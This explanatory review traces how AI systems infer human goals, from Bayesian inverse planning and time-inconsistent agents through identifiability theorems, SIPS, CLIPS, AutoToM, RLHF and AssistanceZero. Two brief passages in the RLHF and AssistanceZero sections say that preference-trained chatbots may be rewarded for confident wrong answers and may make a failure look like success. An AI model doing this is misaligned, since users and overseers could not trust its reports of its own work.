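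The agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees the change in its preferences. A naive planner expects its future self to act on its current preferences, while a sophisticated planner predicts its future choices correctly. In the main example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes the doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route and goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches it. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

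In an invented example, doughnuts are worth 6 on arrival and −2 one step later, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. Over both steps the café is better, by 8 to 4. The doughnut shop is 6 steps from the start and the café is 9, with k = 1 and no penalty for walking. From the start, the café is worth 2/10 + 6/11 = 0.75 and the doughnuts 6/7 − 2/8 = 0.61, so Alice sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 − 2/2 = 5 and the café, still 3 steps away, is worth only 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7, so her preference flips.

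The observer has to infer the preferences, the beliefs, k, β and the type of planner jointly from the path. From Alice's path, the model infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. Other explanations are possible if the model does not assume that she knows the area. She may not know that a second branch of the doughnut shop, closer to her starting point, is open. Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that is closed, so she may have been going there for noodles.

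### Do people reason this way?

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people reach the same conclusions. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and saw it go to the café twice, then watched it take a path like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that said the agent had given in to temptation or avoided it. This supports the model, although the earlier visits had already given them reason to think the agent preferred the café.

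In the second experiment, people got no such hints and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. People and the model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation. Both favoured explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences over those based on temptation, because temptation explains the behaviour only if the values of the café and the doughnuts fall in a narrow range.

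The third experiment bears most directly on value learning, because what the agent chooses most often may not be what it prefers. Fifty people saw the same agent go to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's detour. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the interval includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 people would be about 14 points.

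That 54 and 59 are close also means little, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. But the result does show that people do not simply count choices, since about half of them named the option the agent had chosen less often.

Like Baker's experiments, all three compare the model's inferences with those of other observers, not with anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as one of their priorities for further work.

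### Good predictions, wrong values

Evans returned to the problem with the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in an essay about misspecification, the mismatch between the assumed model of human behaviour and how people actually behave. They point out that a learning algorithm gets feedback only on its predictions of actions. Nobody observes the values themselves, so an error about them can go uncorrected.

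In one worked example, a procrastinator has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer has to infer how much she values finishing. After six days of waiting, a standard IRL model with random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

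More accurate prediction does not reliably fix this. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A system that infers the plan but gets a detail slightly wrong could easily score lower, and a designer who compares the two on accuracy would then pick the wrong one. The designer would discover the mistake only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

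In Steinhardt and Evans's last example, even observing a person in new situations does not reveal his values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but they still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People reject the theory because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss Bob's true values even with unlimited data.

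### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

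A person's reward function cannot be inferred from their policy without assumptions about their planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function.

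Any pair of a reward function and a planner that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves that way anyway. In another, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.

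If a planner p and a reward R explain someone's behaviour, the opposite planner and −R also explain it, with only a couple of extra minus signs. In the junction example, an agent that steps left wants B if it reliably picks the worse action (β = −1). Baker's model excludes this explanation by restricting β to positive values.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that two physical theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But an assistant's choice between R and −R determines whether it helps the person or works against them.

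The proof covers the absurd pairs and the reversed ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that a reasonable account of a person, one that fits human judgements of bias, is more complex than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. One argument is that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. The theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because a simplicity rule that cannot separate R from −R already fails to identify the person's preferences. More data would not help, because the observer starts with the entire policy.

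However, people infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree about what someone prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. Baker's maze experiments in effect measured some of these assumptions, such as the expectation that others take short paths to their goals.

### Which errors are tolerable

Every practical method therefore starts from a model of human behaviour that will be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out mathematically how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable.

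An observer using the noisily rational model can assume the wrong β and still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, as long as the true and assumed values are both positive. If the observer needs only the best policies, the person need not follow the softmax rule at all, provided they sometimes take every action and the best action is always the most likely. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error of any kind. This is a strong argument for Baker's choice rule over Ng and Russell's original condition, even for someone who doubts that people follow softmax exactly.

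Someone who usually gives in to temptation at the doughnut shop fails even the looser condition, because their most likely action there is not the best one by their own long-run preferences.

Errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small such an error is. For example, a reward function might add a bonus for entering a room and subtract an amount later, so that the two cancel exactly at the person's discount factor. The bonus then has no effect on behaviour, so an observer cannot detect it. At a slightly different discount factor the two no longer cancel, and a large enough bonus can make the difference arbitrarily large.

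These are worst cases. Baker's short list of goals contains no such hidden bonuses, so the result matters most for methods that allow any reward function. A related theorem shows that a tiny change in the observed policy can produce a large error, but Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, which is unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward but more accurate models reduced them. It is therefore still worthwhile to model particular biases, as Evans and colleagues do.

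### Replies

One response to the theorem is to accept it and state the assumptions openly. The model of Alice and Beth does this by allowing a few named biases, giving each a limited range, and excluding people who pursue the opposite of what they want. How much an observer can learn depends on how much it assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what works. If the observer assumes only that their performance approaches the best possible over time, in general it can learn only which action they prefer in each state. If it assumes something close to Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function, with a bound on the error that depends on how often they visit each state. The paper acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which real learners do not.

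Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps. They concluded that the approach has significant practical challenges, according to Skalse and Abate. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of such work a promising first try, and describe two assumptions it can use. The learned planner can start out noisily rational and then adapt, or the system can first train on examples with known rewards. Both avoid the theorem's limit by adding information that the behaviour does not contain. The first will probably work best for people whose biases are mild, and the second needs someone to specify what the people in the examples wanted.

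A third possibility is to look for better evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a system may be unable to identify a user's bias from behaviour alone, because a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. The paper therefore turns to intervention. Changing a person's situation and watching the response can separate explanations that agree in the original situation, but not an explanation based on R from its counterpart based on −R, because those two agree in every situation.

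Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection, when they have taken their time, consulted experts or tried out the options. Bob's considered view of smoking may well be a better guide to his values than whether he smokes his next cigarette. This approach also assumes that reflection brings choices closer to values, though many people would accept that assumption. The approach is also hard to apply consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

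## Later AI systems that infer human goals

Baker's agents, like those of Evans and colleagues, form a complete plan before they act, but people often don't. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the mistakes people make when they stop looking for a plan too soon. The paper builds directly on Baker's research. It cites his work from 2007 to 2017, its baseline follows his 2009 set-up, and Tenenbaum is a co-author.

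### Mistakes in planning

Their main puzzle is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. A player who wants the blue gem might use their only key on the nearest door, then find a second locked door behind it. The player wanted the blue gem all along but did not plan far enough ahead.

In the new model, the agent examines a limited number of possible future states, with the limit drawn at random. It then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state it found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. During the search, it examines a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of reaching that state plus the estimated remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets the amount of noise. The model therefore keeps Baker's exponential but uses it to determine which options the agent considers, and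 the agent follows the resulting plan exactly.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends the guesses as the agent moves and drops those that no longer fit, so the observer doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the gem puzzle, SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average, while ordinary Bayesian IRL took 154 seconds and did not converge.

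Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal along ten paths, six of which contained mistakes or ended in failure. SIPS's inferences correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, even though this version of Bayesian IRL could use the full paths in advance. In one path, the player turned back to fetch a second key. People quickly changed their guess to the gem that needed it, but Bayesian IRL still gave another gem a higher probability, because under softmax noise an agent quite often undoes its own moves.

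The advantage in accuracy is less clear. A quarter of the way along a path, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases, against 44 per cent for the favoured baseline. Three-quarters of the way along, the baseline led by 80 per cent to 74. The paths with mistakes also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. A better test used the moves of five human players, whose goals the researchers knew. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks. SIPS needs a short list of possible goals, and it does not model people who plan well and then give in to temptation.

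### Instructions as evidence

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, CLIPS should bring three of each.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both parties and expects the assistant to do its share. It again uses the Boltzmann rule, now applied to joint actions, with a range of possible values for β. It estimates the value of each action by a limited search around the current situation, rather than using a perfect planner, and improves the estimate as it goes. When the person speaks, they mention only a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how likely someone with those steps in mind would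 be to say what the assistant heard. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine this likelihood with the evidence from the person's actions, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

An assistant that treats its own actions as part of the person's plan can mistake its own inactivity for evidence that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this error by updating its estimate of the person's goal only on what the person does and says.

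In 30 gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only the instruction and 0.31 using only the actions. Its goal inferences correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of 100 people, who gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. In a simulated household, the three versions scored 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. Words and actions clearly carry different information, but the researchers designed the problems to show this. They also measured helpfulness with a simulated person whose planning largely matches CLIPS's assumptions. CLIPS can't ask which key someone meant, even though asking would often be the most sensible response.

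### Language models inside the inference

SIPS and CLIPS still needed a person to write down the rules of each puzzle and the list of goals. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for most of that work, and builds explicitly on Baker's 2009 and 2017 papers and *Help or Hinder*. Given a question about someone's mental state, the language model picks out the relevant facts, proposes which mental variables matter and suggests a few possible values for each. It then estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal is to act in a given way. AutoToM applies Bayes' rule to these estimates to infer the person's mental state.

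AutoToM starts with the smallest model that might answer the question. It scores a model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for each mental variable, and adds variables or earlier events while this improves the score. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model includes only the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, and it gives a probability of 0.50. Her goal and action supply the missing evidence, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses.

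With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. With models specified by hand, the average was 82.7 per cent, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. AutoToM keeps Baker's Bayesian structure but drops the planner. It uses a language model's estimates of what people are likely to do in place of calculated values and β, and Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates are sometimes inaccurate.

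*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a method that keeps the planner. A language model turns a task description into formal rules that list the kinds of object and what each action does, and a rational agent plans in the world these rules define. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a method closer to AutoToM, in which a robot builds a structure with a person whose target it cannot see. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target and compares the predictions with the blocks the person places or removes.

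### Preference training is the Boltzmann model with two options

Most chatbots learn what people want in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model r that predicts their choices. They then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

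P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Under the Boltzmann model, someone choosing between A and B picks A with probability exp(β × r(A)) / (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))). With β = 1, the two formulas are identical. Fixing β doesn't restrict the model, because β only sets the scale of the rewards. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 2 gives a 0.88 probability of picking A, as it did for the agent at the junction.

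The formula is much older than Baker's work. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each item in a set of paired comparisons has a positive strength, and that the probability of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing the strength as exp(r) gives the formula above. When Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, they credited Bradley and Terry and called it a special case of Luce's choice rule, so the resemblance to Baker's work is a parallel rather than an influence.

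*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts these methods in one framework by treating every kind of human feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, a comparison is a choice between two answers, and a person at the off switch chooses between stopping the robot and letting it continue. Dragan had cited Baker in 2014, but the framework mainly shows that the methods share a form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an application of this framework, so CLIPS connects the work that followed from Baker with preference learning.

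Preference training lacks the planning in Baker's model, which explains an action by where it leads. A reward model instead scores a finished answer. Preference training also treats all disagreement between raters as noise. If half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the fitted rewards are equal, just as if everyone had been indifferent. If confident wrong answers consistently mislead raters, preference training treats those answers as something the raters value.

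There is good evidence that human choices depart systematically from such a formula. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a data set of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. The standard model applies the softmax rule to each gamble's expected utility. Even with the best utility function a neural network could find, this model predicted choices less well than an unconstrained network. A mixture of classic psychological theories predicted choices as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

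### AssistanceZero

Critics of RLHF at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, would rather train assistants through assistance games. Until recently, these games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and loses 1 for each wrong one.

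An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the human's next move. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

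The simulated human had to be designed as carefully as the assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. One model, trained by reinforcement learning with added randomness, approximates the Boltzmann model. It predicted people's actions worst, with an error score of 12.2, against 1.9 for the best model, which imitated people. It also finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. The models that imitated people built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination, in which a search for good moves starts from what an imitation model would do. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as pure imitation and built at about the same pace as people.

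This counts against using the Boltzmann model to predict behaviour step by step in a task with thousands of possible actions, but it doesn't show that people's choices fail to reveal their goals. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the model to Luce and to later work by Ziebart and colleagues. They cite CLIPS but nothing by Chris Baker, so AssistanceZero builds on CIRL and is only indirectly linked to inverse planning.

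In the final test, human players built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 4.0 for an expert human, and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

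Building alone is the right comparison because whether someone helped depends on what would have happened without them. The psychologists Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give the example of a child who may intend to help with the shopping but only slow it down. Inverse planning recovers the child's intention but doesn't show whether the child helped. An assistant could likewise infer a person's goals perfectly and still not help.

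Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. They suggest training chatbots in an assistance game where one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the conversation completed the task. This training would give a chatbot an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to make a failure look like success. It would rely on the language model playing the user to model people.

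*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical successor with Russell again a co-author, studies how well a human and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture about computational difficulty is false.

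The 63 per cent figure is a worst case, and many real tasks should be easier. The guarantee also has limited practical use, because the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. The theorem does not cover a person who behaves like Baker's noisy planner, or like Alice on her way to the café.

### Why people value things

All of these systems represent what a person wants as a goal or a reward. Zhi-Xuan, the lead researcher on SIPS and CLIPS, and coauthors including Micah Carroll have since argued that this is a poor picture of human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that assigning a number to each outcome leaves out the meaning of values such as kindness and assumes that a person can rank any two options. Someone may find neither of two careers better than the other, and a slightly higher salary in one may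 not settle the matter, as it would if the careers were exactly equal in value. The Boltzmann model can reproduce this hesitation only by treating it as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a related complaint but draws a more optimistic conclusion. A utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. This matters because most of people's values never show in their actions. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since it threatens health and safety.

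De Font-Reaulx proposes extending Bayesian theory of mind, credited to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, to infer values from other values. An outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they care about. Suppose Miriam rates flu at −100 and being well at 0, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, less whatever she dislikes about the injection. If she believed she was immune, this benefit would be zero. An AI system that knew her beliefs and basic values could work this out without observing whether she gets vaccinated.

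The best defence of reward functions is that planning already makes this distinction. Baker's hungry student walks round a corner only because a better food truck may be there, so the model assigns reward to the food, and the walk has value only as a means. Ordinary IRL would infer the wrong reward for Miriam if its model of the world contained vaccines but not flu. With flu in the model, it could infer the right one, though her behaviour might fit both. On this view, IRL needs a richer model of the world and a better prior to interpret her behaviour, but it can keep the reward function.

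That reply does not help with the two careers, and neither does de Font-Reaulx's formula, which still gives each outcome a single number. The proposal also depends heavily on getting a person's beliefs right. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless.

### Language models without a planning model

A language model may have learned much of this structure from text, in which case an explicit planning model would add little. The *AutoToM* tests include language models answering directly, so the two approaches can be compared. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

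| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short stories about who knows what) | 77.0 | 71.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM (everyday stories like Kavya's) | 82.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA (long records of household activity) | 44.0 | 50.8 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 63.6 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about others' beliefs) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

On everyday stories, Gemini 2.0 Pro did as well without a planning model as AutoToM did with one. AutoToM's lead was largest where the answer depends on a long series of actions, the kind of evidence Baker's model was built for. Results from the gem puzzles in CLIPS fit this pattern. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave the true goal an average probability of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four gems. However, it saw only the last frame of each animation, so it may have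 misread the maze rather than misunderstood the player.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) used a task similar to Baker's food trucks. When GPT-4o worked through the steps of inverse planning, its inferences correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer. No model's inferences correlated significantly when it answered directly or after ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The study had no human participants, so the correlations measure agreement with the theory.

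These language models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. A revised version of *AutoToM*, published later in 2025, still outperformed large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That result is also about a year old, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than they would be with models in use at the end of 2026. A more lasting limitation is that most of the benchmarks' stories are computer-generated and each question has a correct answer. The benchmarks can show that a model recognises the goal a character was given, but there is no such answer against which to check what a model infers about a real user's values.
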